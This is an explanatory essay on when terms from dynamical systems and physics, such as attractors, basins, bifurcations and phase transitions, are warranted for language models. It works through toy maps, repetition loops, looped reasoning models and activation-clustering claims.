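# When dynamical-systems language about language models is warranted and when it misleads

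## What attractors, basins and phase transitions are, and how to test for them

A dynamical system is anything whose condition at one moment determines, or gives the odds of, its condition at the next. Examples include a swinging pendulum and an insect population from one summer to the next. Mathematicians have terms for what such systems do in the long run, such as settling down, repeating a cycle, or lingering near one condition and then leaving it. Physicists have related terms for how matter changes at a certain temperature or pressure, as when water freezes. Researchers now apply both sets of terms to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write that two chatbots in conversation end up in an attractor, that a prompt can move a model into a different basin, or that a model acquires a skill during training in a phase transition.

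Calling something an attractor, a basin or a phase transition implies a prediction. For an attractor, the prediction is that the system will return to the same state after a small disturbance. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, while a ball on a flat table stays where the nudge leaves it, but you can't tell them apart by watching them at rest. A paper that reports only where a model's text settled has therefore not yet tested whether that state is an attractor.

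### What moves in a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text it receives as input when it produces the next token: the prompt plus whatever it has generated so far, up to some maximum length. From the context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in OpenAI's early model GPT-2. The program then turns the scores into probabilities. If token a has score z(a) and the sampling temperature is T, then

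p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random with these odds, adds it to the context and repeats the computation. Sampling temperature makes the choice more predictable when it is low and more random when it is high. Take two tokens whose scores differ by 2. At T = 1 the odds between them are about 7 to 1, at T = 0.5 about 55 to 1, and at T = 2 less than 3 to 1.

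Treating a language model as a dynamical system requires naming a state and an update rule. The state is everything you need to know about the system now to predict what it will do next, either exactly or as probabilities. A pendulum's state includes its velocity as well as its position, because it can pass through the same position moving left or right. The update rule turns the present state into the next one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) finds three such pairs of state and update rule in a language model, and people often switch between them without saying so.

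Within a single computation, the state consists of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Each layer adds something to them, so the rule is x(next layer) = x + f(x). This is an unusual dynamical system because every layer has its own f and the updates stop after between 6 and about 100 steps, so there is no long run in which the state could settle. A looped model repeatedly applies the same block of layers to its internal state before it answers, so its rule stays the same throughout, and it can run for many more steps.

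When text generation is treated as a dynamical system, the state is the whole context and the rule is to sample a token and append it. In larger loops, a complete reply becomes part of the next input. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, separates the model from the context-update rule, which determines how the next input is built. The same model forms one dynamical system when the rule appends each reply to a growing transcript and a different one when the rule keeps only the newest reply.

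In training, the state is the model's weights, w, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it computes. Plain gradient descent updates them by the rule w(next) = w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and η is the step size. Real runs use random batches of data, which make the updates noisy, and change the step size on a schedule, so the rule itself changes over time. If the optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, as the Adam method does, the state also includes those averages.

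Researchers also plot models' test scores against their number of weights. Each model is trained separately, so no update rule turns a model with one billion weights into one with ten billion. "Attractor" and "basin" therefore have no meaning for this comparison, although one can still ask whether it contains a phase transition.

### A worked example

Almost every term in this vocabulary fits into one small map, whose state is a single number x:

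x(next) = x + 0.5(rx − x³).

Here r is a control parameter, a quantity that someone sets and varies from outside. With r = 1 and a starting value of 0.1, the next values are 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97, and after that they stay at 1 to two decimal places. The points −1, 0 and 1 are fixed points, states that the update rule leaves unchanged.

A small disturbance grows near the fixed point 0 but shrinks near 1. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the disturbance by the slope of the rule, which for this map is 1 + 0.5(r − 3x²). At 0 the slope is 1.5, so a small deviation grows by half at each step. At 1 the slope is zero, and a state pushed to 1.1 moves to 0.98 in one step. A fixed point attracts its neighbours when the slope lies between −1 and 1. When the state consists of many numbers, a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope, and all its eigenvalues must have absolute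 value below one. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states approach, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. This map has two attractors, at 1 and −1.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. A start at 0.001 goes to 1 and a start at −0.001 goes to −1, so 0 is a boundary between basins. There are other boundaries, since a start at 1.8 overshoots to −0.22 on the first step and finishes at −1. So even in a cubic system with one variable, nearness to an attractor is a poor guide to which basin a state belongs to.

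Small changes to the map can illustrate saddle points and limit cycles. If the state also includes a second number y that halves at every step, the point where x and y are both zero pulls states in along y and pushes them away along x, which makes it a saddle point. A trajectory can come close to a saddle, slow down there, and then leave. A limit cycle is a set of states that the system visits in turn, over and over, and changing the step size can produce one. With r = 1, the map is gradient descent on the loss (x² − 1)²/4 with a step size of 0.5. As Farid points out, this procedure stops settling at a resting point once the step size passes 1. At 1.05 the state ends up alternating between 0.87 and 1.09, and near 1.6 it moves irregularly and jumps between positive and negative values.

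With the step size back at 0.5, we can vary r. When r = −1, the only fixed point is 0, and it attracts. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to about 0.05, then about 0.025, and keeps shrinking toward 0. When r rises above zero, 0 stops attracting and two new attractors split off from it, at √r and −√r. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of attractors as a setting of the system varies. Close to the bifurcation, the state changes slowly. At r = 0.01 there is an attractor at 0.1, but a state that starts at 0.001 needs more than a thousand steps to reach 0.09. Someone who stopped after 200 steps would see a value still below 0.003 and might mistake it for a fixed point.

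The attractors at ±√r grow out of zero without a jump, and lowering r again retraces the same path. Other bifurcations show hysteresis, which means that the state depends on history and the change happens at different settings on the way up and on the way down. For example, if we hold r at 1 and add a push h inside the bracket, the rule becomes x + 0.5(x − x³ + h). If the state starts at the positive attractor and we slowly lower h, it stays positive until h reaches about −0.385, where the positive attractor vanishes and the state falls to the negative one. If we then raise h, the state stays negative until h reaches about +0.385.

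Finally, add a small random number at each step. The state now jitters around 1 for a long time until a run of negative draws carries it past 0, after which it jitters around −1. Each side is now metastable, meaning that the noisy system stays there for a long time but eventually leaves. Farid simulated a particle drifting continuously in the same double well and recovered Kramers' law, which says that the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. By that formula, a noise strength of 0.06 gives an average wait of about 290 time units, and halving the noise raises it to about 18,500. An observer who watches for a few hundred units cannot distinguish the quieter system from one that never leaves.

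Almost exactly the same law describes how language models escape repetition loops. At low temperature, GPT-2 often repeats a phrase over and over. Farid shows that its chance of breaking out shrinks exponentially with the score gap between the loop's next token and the highest-scoring alternative, divided by the sampling temperature T. The gap corresponds to the barrier and T to the noise.

### Why the basins of sampled text leak

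Suppose the context holds at most K tokens, and that once it is full each new token pushes out the oldest. Generation is then a finite Markov chain, meaning that the number of possible contexts is finite and the probabilities for the next context depend only on the present one. If the program samples from the full vocabulary, every token has a probability above zero. There is therefore a chance, however small, of getting from any full context to any other in K steps, so no group of full contexts is sealed off from the rest.

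Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run odds over contexts, and that it approaches those odds whatever the prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the general requirement that every context can eventually lead to every other and that the chain has no fixed period. The chain therefore cannot have two separate basins that each keep their text forever, because they would need two sets of long-run odds. Whatever looks like a basin in sampled text is at most metastable. The argument also covers loops in which each reply replaces the last, as long as replies have a maximum length and any reply can follow any other.

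How much this matters in practice depends on how long it takes. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-style model on a sequence of 0s and 1s, with a context of three tokens and so only 14 possible contexts. The model reached its long-run odds after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2 it had not reached them after a million. A full-sized model has more possible contexts than anyone could write down, and no conversation will last long enough to forget its prompt this way. A metastable state can therefore still matter in practice, just as diamond is durable even though it is a metastable form of carbon.

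The theorem has two exceptions, and both occur in real experiments. One concerns samplers that set some probabilities to exactly zero. Top-p sampling does this by keeping only the most probable tokens, enough to reach a total such as 0.9, and discarding the rest. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that if the next token of a repeated phrase has a probability of at least 0.9, it becomes the only candidate at that setting. When this holds at every position from some repetition onwards, the loop cannot end. They repeated passages up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven open models. At top-p 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, compared with none under pure sampling. Always taking the top token can have the same effect. A sampler setting can therefore determine whether a text loop has a true attractor,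 which makes that setting part of the update rule.

The other exception is a transcript that only grows. Each state is longer than the one before, so the system never returns to an earlier state and, strictly speaking, has no fixed points or cycles. Farid notes that statements about loops in such a transcript describe a projection, which is a partial view such as the last few hundred tokens. As the transcript grows, the chance of leaving a loop can also change. Let q(n) be that chance during the nth repetition. Chen and Wang show that, when no token is ever ruled out, the loop has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the sum of all the q(n) is finite. If the chance stays at 0.1, the sum is infinite and escape is certain. But if it starts at 0.1 and halves with each repetition, the sum is 0.2 and about 81 per cent of such loops never end. In GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research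 models, Farid found that the barrier to escape rises over the first repetitions and then levels off. This suggests that under pure sampling the models eventually leave the loop, though the wait may exceed any practical text length.

### Bifurcation, phase transition and crossover

A phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of many parts. The change becomes singular, meaning that some measured quantity has a real jump or kink, only as the system grows without limit. The abrupt change at r = 0 in the map above is not a phase transition, because the map has only one variable. Physicists track phase transitions with an order parameter, a measured quantity whose value distinguishes the phases. For a magnet, this is the magnetisation, the average direction of its atomic spins.

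Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why the limit matters. In the standard model of a magnet, every average comes from a sum of exponentials with one term per arrangement of the spins. A finite sum of exponentials is smooth, so a finite magnet can change steeply but cannot jump. For example, if N spins are locked rigidly together in a weak magnetic field h, their average direction is tanh(Nh). At h = 0.01, that gives 0.01 for a single spin, 0.76 for a hundred, and almost exactly 1 for ten thousand. As N grows, the curve approaches a step at h = 0. A transition is first-order if the order parameter jumps, as it does here, and continuous if the size of the jump shrinks to zero but a singularity remains.

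A simplified equation can have a bifurcation even when the system it describes has no phase transition. Kadanoff's account shows this for mean field theory, which replaces each spin's neighbours by their average. The magnetisation m at zero field then obeys m = tanh(mT*/T), where T* is the predicted critical temperature. Above T* the only solution is 0. Below it two more appear, one positive and one negative, just as in the map when r passes zero. But the equation also predicts a transition in a small closed system and in a one-dimensional chain, and neither has one. Kadanoff calls the prediction for small systems "a grave failure of mean field theory".

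Phase transitions are still related to the Markov chain. Given enough time, a small simulated magnet visits every arrangement of its spins, which average zero, while a large one gets stuck pointing one way. We can think of the two directions as metastable states whose lifetimes grow without bound as the magnet gets larger.

Real systems are finite, yet they undergo phase transitions such as the freezing of water. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, argue that a large finite system can properly count as having a phase transition if the behaviour of ever larger systems converges on that of the infinite system. Finite-size scaling puts this comparison into practice by testing whether a change sharpens with system size in the way a phase transition requires. If it does not, the change is a crossover, which may be rapid but stays smooth however large the system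 is.

Particle physicists have applied the test to two closely related systems and got opposite results. They simulate the strong nuclear force in boxes of different volumes and measure the susceptibility, which is how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push. The susceptibility peaks at the temperature where the matter changes character, but a peak in a single box doesn't show whether the change is a first-order transition or a crossover. In a first-order transition the peak grows in proportion to the volume, and *Lattice QCD* (2014) reports this growth in a simplified theory without quarks. In a crossover the height and width of the peak level off at constant values, as *Recent Result in QCD Thermodynamics from the Lattice* (2007) explains. *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model* applied the test with quarks included. The largest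 box had eight times the volume of the smallest, so a first-order transition would have made the peak eight times higher. The peak did not grow in that way, and the physicists concluded that the change is a crossover.

### Tests that a claim can fail

A claim about attractors, basins or phase transitions must first specify a state and a rule for how that state changes. Many experiments on text don't record the state itself but a summary of it, such as a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the latest reply. Two conversations can have identical last replies and continue differently because their earlier parts differ. A summary can stand in for the state only if contexts with the same summary always have the same odds for what follows.

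To show that a system has an attractor, one disturbs it and checks whether it returns. If the system is noisy, one also has to compare the disturbed run with an undisturbed run from the same start, because noise alone can make runs diverge. Kaplanski's baseline for this comparison, the stochastic floor, is how often two undisturbed runs from the same start end differently through random sampling alone. In the noisy version of the map, two runs that both start at exactly 0 finish on opposite sides half the time, so if runs disagree 50 per cent of the time after a push, the push may have had no effect. A system that moves after a push and returns ten steps later has passed the test, but a measurement taken too early would make it look as if it had escaped.

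A basin must have an edge that we can locate. In the map, we can take one starting point that goes to 1 and another that goes to −1, then repeatedly halve the interval between them, each time keeping the half whose ends have different outcomes. With noise, the equivalent of the edge is the point from which a run of a stated length is equally likely to reach either outcome. Sorting finished texts into clusters does not locate an edge, because a clustering program will divide even a smooth spread of texts into as many groups as its user requests.

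To test a claim that a change is first-order, an experimenter can move the control parameter slowly up and then slowly down, and look for hysteresis, where the system follows a different path in each direction. The system must carry its state from one setting to the next, because restarting it at each setting erases the history that hysteresis depends on. A system that responds slowly can also produce a gap between the two paths by lagging behind a fast sweep, so the experimenter should repeat the sweep more slowly and check whether the gap closes.

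A phase transition must sharpen with size, but it is often unclear what "size" means for a language model. It could be text length or network width, for example. If the number of weights is already the control parameter, as in plots of ability against scale, it cannot also be the size that grows without limit, so the claim needs another quantity for that role. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed one model of 3.6 million weights as it learned to write in the style of Shakespeare, and found that several word statistics shifted together early in training. This is evidence of an abrupt change, but results from a single model size cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover.

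Last, the pattern should be absent from a simple null model, a system known to lack the structure in question. Physicists associate continuous transitions with correlations that fall off with distance as a power law, far more slowly than an exponential, and some researchers have looked for this pattern in generated text. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, built an artificial language from a branching tree of rules, so that they knew the exact probability of every next token, and sampled from it at many temperatures. The correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tried, with an exponent that changed smoothly and no sign of a critical point. This is because correlations fall exponentially with distance along the tree's branches, but that distance grows only as the logarithm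 of the distance in the text, and an exponential of a logarithm is a power law.

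## Looped reasoning models: fixed points that can be located

Researchers were finding fixed points inside trained neural networks years before chatbots became common. They worked with recurrent neural networks, which read input one piece at a time and keep a running list of numbers, the state, that they update at every step. If you run such a network until it stops moving, you find its attractors but usually miss its saddle points, because trajectories leave a saddle again. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, got around this by searching for stillness directly. If F(x) is the velocity of the state x, they define

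q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is zero only at fixed points, and have an optimiser push q down from many starting states. At each point it finds, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes show which directions attract and which repel.

One of their networks had 1,000 units and had to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each setting of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions each. Sussillo and Barak then increased the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to move it to the new memory. So they located the boundary between two basins by calculation, then confirmed it by disturbing the network.

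Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to language. Their networks processed reviews word by word and classified each review as favourable or unfavourable. With the input held at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a line. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. Such a line is called a line attractor. Nearby states move toward it, but a push along it leaves the state at a new resting place, so the network can keep a running tally. The tally does fade. If a disturbance is multiplied by λ with each word, it lasts for roughly 1/|ln λ| words, so λ = 0.999 gives about 1,000. They measured about that duration for the slowest direction in a network trained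 on Yelp reviews, which average some 175 words.

While such a network reads a real review, each new word changes the input and therefore the rule that updates the state. The fixed points describe what the network would do if it received no more words.

### How a looped model works

Looped models avoid this complication, because they receive the whole problem x at once and it stays the same while the loop runs. On each pass, the repeated block of layers updates the internal state z:

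z(next) = f(z; x).

In one model that solves Sudoku puzzles, z consists of 97 positions with 512 numbers each, or about 50,000 numbers. Usually z starts random. A model may have layers before the loop that encode the problem and layers after it that turn z into an answer. Many designs feed x back in on every pass, which engineers call input injection. The model samples no text inside the loop. Unless its designers add noise, z and x together determine everything that follows, so z is a true state when x is held fixed.

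Looped models can settle to a fixed point, but not all of them do. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 passes on school mathematics problems. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Meta's Llama quickly settled, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro is the only one of the four without input injection. The researchers also built untrained models with and without injection. Every model without it was unstable, and models that rescaled their activations the way Ouro does were unstable even with it.

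They also trained small copies of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the old state carries over into the next pass, apart from the nonlinear part of the update. Training used at most 16 passes. With ρ at 0.25, the state settled and predictions stayed good well beyond 16 passes, but with ρ at 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

Even in a model that usually settles, the states of a few tokens circle or slide indefinitely. Blayney and colleagues counted these tokens in Huginn over a full mathematics test set. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question), about 0.02 per cent of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The rate was 0.14 per cent with a long system prompt describing Huginn as a thoughtful, methodical assistant, and 0.01 per cent with a short one about mathematics. Replacing every token of the long prompt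 with meaningless padding gave 0.05 per cent, so length can't be the whole explanation. It makes sense that the prompt matters, because it is part of x, and changing x changes the rule. The researchers warn that the absolute rates depend heavily on thresholds they chose by eye. Their program also counts a token as settled if its state stays close in direction to where it ends up, so it would miss a small enough orbit.

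### Disturbing a state near its fixed point

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested how the state responds to a disturbance in two small puzzle solvers, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. They located fixed points that decode to correct solutions and computed the slopes at those points. The slowest-shrinking part of a disturbance changes sign on every pass in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model and spirals inwards in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

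They then took states on their way to the fixed point, halved or removed only this slow part, and let the original model continue. They predicted from the slopes alone, with no fitted numbers, how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner it would settle. Both predictions closely matched the results, which is direct evidence that these fixed points are attractors. But the push was small and along only one mode of motion, so the experiment doesn't show how large the basins are.

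Researchers can predict bifurcations in looped models just as precisely, at least in tiny ones. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained networks to decide whether a number h is positive or negative and to hold on to the decision after the evidence disappears. All fifteen networks in the main set reached perfect accuracy. Kim then followed the fixed point for one decision while increasing the evidence against it. In some networks this fixed point met a saddle and both vanished, a bifurcation known as a fold. Close to a fold, a single combination u of the network's numbers obeys

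u(next) = u + gε + bu²,

where ε is the distance past the fold and g and b come from the derivatives of the trained network. The state needs about π/(2√(gbε)) passes to get through the gap that the vanished fixed point leaves behind, so a problem four times closer to the fold takes twice as long. At the same distance on the other side, where the fixed point still exists, each pass multiplies a small disturbance by 1 − 2√(gbε). Multiply the passage time by 2√(gbε) and everything cancels except π. Kim measured 3.146 ± 0.017 in seven networks.

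Of ten networks that performed the same task and differed only in their random starting weights, five had folds. In another, the fixed point remained but lost its stability, nearby states wandered within bounds, and the law for passage times no longer held. Another kept both decisions stable over the whole range of h that Kim explored, and the other three had only one attractor to begin with. Kim calls these alternatives "dynamical phases" but notes that there is no thermodynamic limit, so they are types of bifurcation and not phases in the physicist's sense.

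### Basins sorted by waiting time

The broadest claims about looped models come from Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*. They set out to explain why reasoning models take so long on hard problems, and they studied four architectures, each on its own kind of task:

| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium Reasoner | Sudoku |
| Fixed-Point Reasoning Model | finding a path through a maze |
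| Parcae, a language model with 140 million weights | Countdown: combining given numbers to reach a target |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC: inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids |

For each problem, they kept the model and the input fixed and varied only the starting state. The state space has 50,000 dimensions, too many to map in full, so they took random two-dimensional slices through it. For each slice, they took a base state z₀ and two random directions u and v, then ran the model from z₀ + au + bv for a 200 by 200 grid of values of a and b. They coloured each point by its settling time, the number of passes until the decoded answer stopped changing. The maps were smooth for easy problems and intricate for hard ones, where starting states that settled quickly lay close to others that settled slowly.

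The basins in these maps are unusual because they group starting states by how long they take to reach the same answer, not by where they end up. All the starts agree partly because Lai and colleagues excluded from their statistics any slice in which fewer than 90 per cent of starts reached the model's final solution. They also timed how long the answer took to settle, but the state can keep changing after that. Park and Rusch built a model whose internal state can keep rotating after its answer is final.

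Looped models do have basins in the ordinary sense. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) ran their own model from 512 random starts on each of 256 Sudoku puzzles. On some puzzles nearly all starts led to the correct solution, on others some starts led to correct end states and some to incorrect ones, and on others no start succeeded. They use "attractor" loosely, for any stable long-run outcome. They trained the model with random starting states and added noise to make correct outcomes easier to reach.

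A stable fixed point can therefore be a wrong answer, although *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reaching one as the sign that a model has finished reasoning. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) mapped two competing end points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, one correct and one wrong. When they started the model nearer the correct point, it solved the puzzle in one or two steps. When they started it nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for many steps, sometimes until the run ended. They call both points attractors, but the loop has no noise, so a state cannot leave an attractor. In the runs that escaped, the wrong answer must have been a saddle or a bottleneck. In the runs that did not escape, it may or may not have been an attractor.

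Lai and colleagues used basin entropy to measure how intricate their maps were. They divided each map into small boxes, computed −Σ p ln p over the settling times in each box, where p is the share of starts with a given time, and averaged over boxes. A box scores 0 if every start takes eight passes, and 0.69 if half take eight and half take nine. In all four models, problems that needed more passes on average had higher basin entropy.

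Some of this correlation would arise without any fractal. If every start finishes within three passes, a box can hold at most three different values, while a longer run allows many more. A better test is to measure how the fraction of neighbouring pairs with different settling times changes with the distance between the two starts. This fraction varies as the distance raised to a power α. For regions with smooth borders, α is 1, so halving the distance halves the fraction. If α is 0.1, halving the fraction requires a distance about 1,000 times smaller, so knowing the starting state more precisely hardly helps you predict the settling time.

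Lai and colleagues estimated α for the whole collection of maps and magnified individual examples. Some stayed equally rough under magnification, as a fractal should. Others were "slim fractals", whose roughness fades until the borders are ordinary curves. None of these maps can contain new detail at every scale, because each comes from a smooth rule that runs for a bounded number of passes (24 for the Equilibrium Reasoner). "Fractal" therefore describes the pattern only over a range of scales.

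### Lyapunov exponents and transient chaos

Lai and colleagues attribute the intricate maps to transient chaos. Chaos can be measured with the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which is the average exponential rate at which a small gap between neighbouring trajectories grows or shrinks. A gap d becomes about d·e^(λt) after t steps. With λ = 0.1 the gap grows tenfold in 23 steps, and with λ = −0.1 it shrinks to a tenth in the same time.

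In a chaotic system, trajectories stay within bounds while nearby ones keep separating, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive in the long run. A model that always settles at a stable fixed point cannot be chaotic in this sense. In transient chaos, trajectories separate and move erratically for a while before they settle. Researchers can detect this with finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which cover only a limited number of steps.

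Lai and colleagues compare the process to a Plinko board, where two balls dropped from almost the same spot bounce off the pegs differently but both end up at the bottom. The pegs correspond to saddles in the model. In a two-dimensional projection of the states, fast runs went almost straight to the solution, while slow runs made detours and lingered in places. At these stops the state decoded to nearly right answers, which were paths into dead ends in mazes and grids with a repeated digit in Sudoku.

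The researchers also computed an indicator of the maximum distance between decoded answers from neighbouring starts. The model switched between candidate answers most often on puzzles with high values. This supports the picture less than it might seem to, because both quantities come from changes in the decoded answer.

Separation near a saddle isn't enough to show chaos, even transient chaos. In the one-variable map x(next) = x + 0.5(x − x³), the gap between trajectories starting at 0.001 and 0.002 grows by about half at each early step, which gives a positive finite-time exponent of about 0.41. Both trajectories then settle at 1 without any chaos along the way. Transient chaos needs a tangle of unstable paths that repeatedly scatters trajectories, and the usual sign of such a tangle is a fractal pattern of settling times. The case for transient chaos is therefore strongest in the models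 whose maps stayed rough under magnification. For the slim fractals, Lai and colleagues suggest a variant in which the tangle decays, as in a double pendulum that loses energy to friction.

### Wrong answers that lose their stability

To find out where the saddles come from, Lai and colleagues trained a small looped transformer on systems of eight linear equations in eight unknowns. Arithmetic is modulo 3 (only the remainder after division by 3 counts), so each unknown is 0, 1 or 2 and there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate solutions. They analysed the loop on new problems at many points during training. The weights are constant while the loop runs, so they act as its control parameters.

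Early in training, the loop had many stable fixed points, each with its own basin, and most were wrong answers. Trajectories moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point, and all the finite-time exponents were negative. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became saddles, with unstable directions that the researchers counted from the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes. Trajectories still slowed near the wrong answers but then moved on to the correct solution. The share of correct answers and the basin entropy rose abruptly at this point in training.

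They then separated the unknowns found by direct substitution from those that require several steps of elimination. Only the second group produced positive exponents, which suggests that the scattering comes from the multi-step part of the calculation and not from the loop itself.

This is the most complete case in the study. The researchers sorted starting states by where they ended up, counted unstable directions and tracked how both changed during training, so "attractor", "saddle" and "bifurcation" have their literal meanings here. The evidence comes from one small model on one kind of problem. Other networks also learn abruptly, but most have no loop in which an answer could be a fixed point.

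The evidence for saddles is less direct in the four larger models. It consists mainly of stretches where the state moves slowly and neighbouring states move apart. But a state can also slow down where there is no fixed point, as in Kim's networks just past a fold. A search like Sussillo and Barak's, started from the slow stretches, could distinguish saddles from slow regions with no fixed point.

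### Do the findings extend to models that reason in text?

Even among looped models, the length of the delay depends on the network as well as the problem, so Lai and colleagues go too far when they conclude that slowdowns are an inevitable consequence of hard problems in modern AI models. Kim's networks solved the same task with equal accuracy, but they slowed down according to different laws, and in some cases had no fold to slow them. Park and Rusch's redesigned model stopped after a median of 27 steps on difficult Sudokus, compared with 122 for the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model on which they based it, and was more accurate. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model can also fail on puzzles that are too easy. When Ren and Liu gave it Sudokus with only a row or a single cell missing, it stayed at the correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to its training data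 solved the problem.

The larger gap is between looped models and the reasoning models most people use, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Lai and colleagues mention such models when they introduce the problem of overthinking, but they tested only looped models. Only one of the four is a language model. It is small, and they retrained it for Countdown, with each pass changing the state less than in the original model.

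A chain of thought is a sampled transcript that only grows, so it has no fixed point to reach, and the model stops when it produces an end marker. The smallest possible change to a transcript is one token, so no one can shift it by an arbitrarily small amount. Small changes could still have large effects on how long the model reasons. One could test this by changing a single token early in the reasoning, sampling many continuations with and without the change, and checking whether their lengths differ by more than sampling alone would produce and whether that excess grows with the difficulty of the problem.

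## Claims of basins and tipping points within one answer of an ordinary model

Ordinary language models are transformers that run each layer only once per token, unlike looped models. By the time the first layer runs again, the input contains a new token. Anyone who says such a model settles somewhere must first specify which sequence of states they mean.

One option is to follow a token's activations from layer to layer, but then the update rule changes at every step. Another is to stay at one layer and follow the activations from each token to the next. However, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, conclude that a single vector of activations can't represent the state, because the next step depends on everything in the context window.

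That leaves the text itself. The program stores activations from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. So two runs with the same text so far have the same odds for everything that follows, unless someone tampers with the activations.

### Prompts that gather in one layer

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 28 prompts, seven on each of four fictional worlds: Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and The Lord of the Rings. The prompts shared almost no keywords, yet their activations formed four separate groups at layer 24. Programming languages formed groups at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27. Chytas and Singh suggest that the layers act like an iterated function system, a set of maps that each shrink distances. Applying such a system repeatedly draws any starting set toward one final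 set, called its attractor. They propose that each concept has its own attractor.

Their best evidence comes from using average activations to change a model's output. They averaged the activations of toxic comments at layer 16 and subtracted that average from every token's activations while a model rewrote such comments. The toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7. An existing method that needs paired examples reached 39.5, though its rewrites scored higher on text quality. In another experiment, they gave the model a block of code and added the average for a different programming language, and the model translated the code without being told to. These averages clearly capture something the model uses.

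Finding that the states of different prompts cluster together doesn't show that a state pushed away from the cluster would return, as it would to an attractor. Suppose one layer computes 0.1x + 5 and the next computes 20x. The first layer turns the inputs 1, 2 and 3 into a tight cluster of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, but the second spreads them out to 102, 104 and 106. Chytas and Singh choose the layer where their groups stand out most clearly and take the average activation there as the attractor. But the attractor of an iterated function system must map onto itself, and the next layer moves these states on.

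They also fit a shrinking map to each concept. They look for a matrix M and a vector t such that repeatedly applying v(next) = Mv + t carries the activations at layer 0 to those at layer 24. They require M to shrink distances, so the shrinking is an assumption of the fit, not a result. Any tight cluster will pass, because setting M to zero and t to the cluster's average sends every prompt to the middle of the cluster. The fit also uses a separate map for each concept, while the model processes all four worlds with the same layers. A single map that shrinks all distances has only one fixed point, so it could not produce four attractors.

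The steering experiments don't show whether the model has basins, because they keep pushing the activations for as long as the model writes. A sustained push would change the output along any direction that later layers respond to, whether or not there is a basin. A better test would shift the activations only once. For example, one could shift a Narnia prompt's activations partway toward the Star Wars group at an early layer and see whether the remaining layers return them to the Narnia group.

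Jaca and colleagues made a related measurement in two other models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion weights. A small random disturbance grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. If every layer shrank distances, the disturbance would have shrunk from the start. This counts against the idea that the layers shrink distances in general, though it doesn't rule out attraction in Llama along the particular directions that separate concepts.

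### Wrong answers that persist

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) looks for basins in the course of an answer. Akarlar took 61 prompts that tend to produce hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and sampled 20 completions of each from the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two false completions. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, it correctly answered Naypyidaw 3 times and gave wrong answers, such as Yangon, 17 times. Akarlar calls this "bifurcation", but no setting changes between completions, which differ because the program draws different tokens from the same probabilities.

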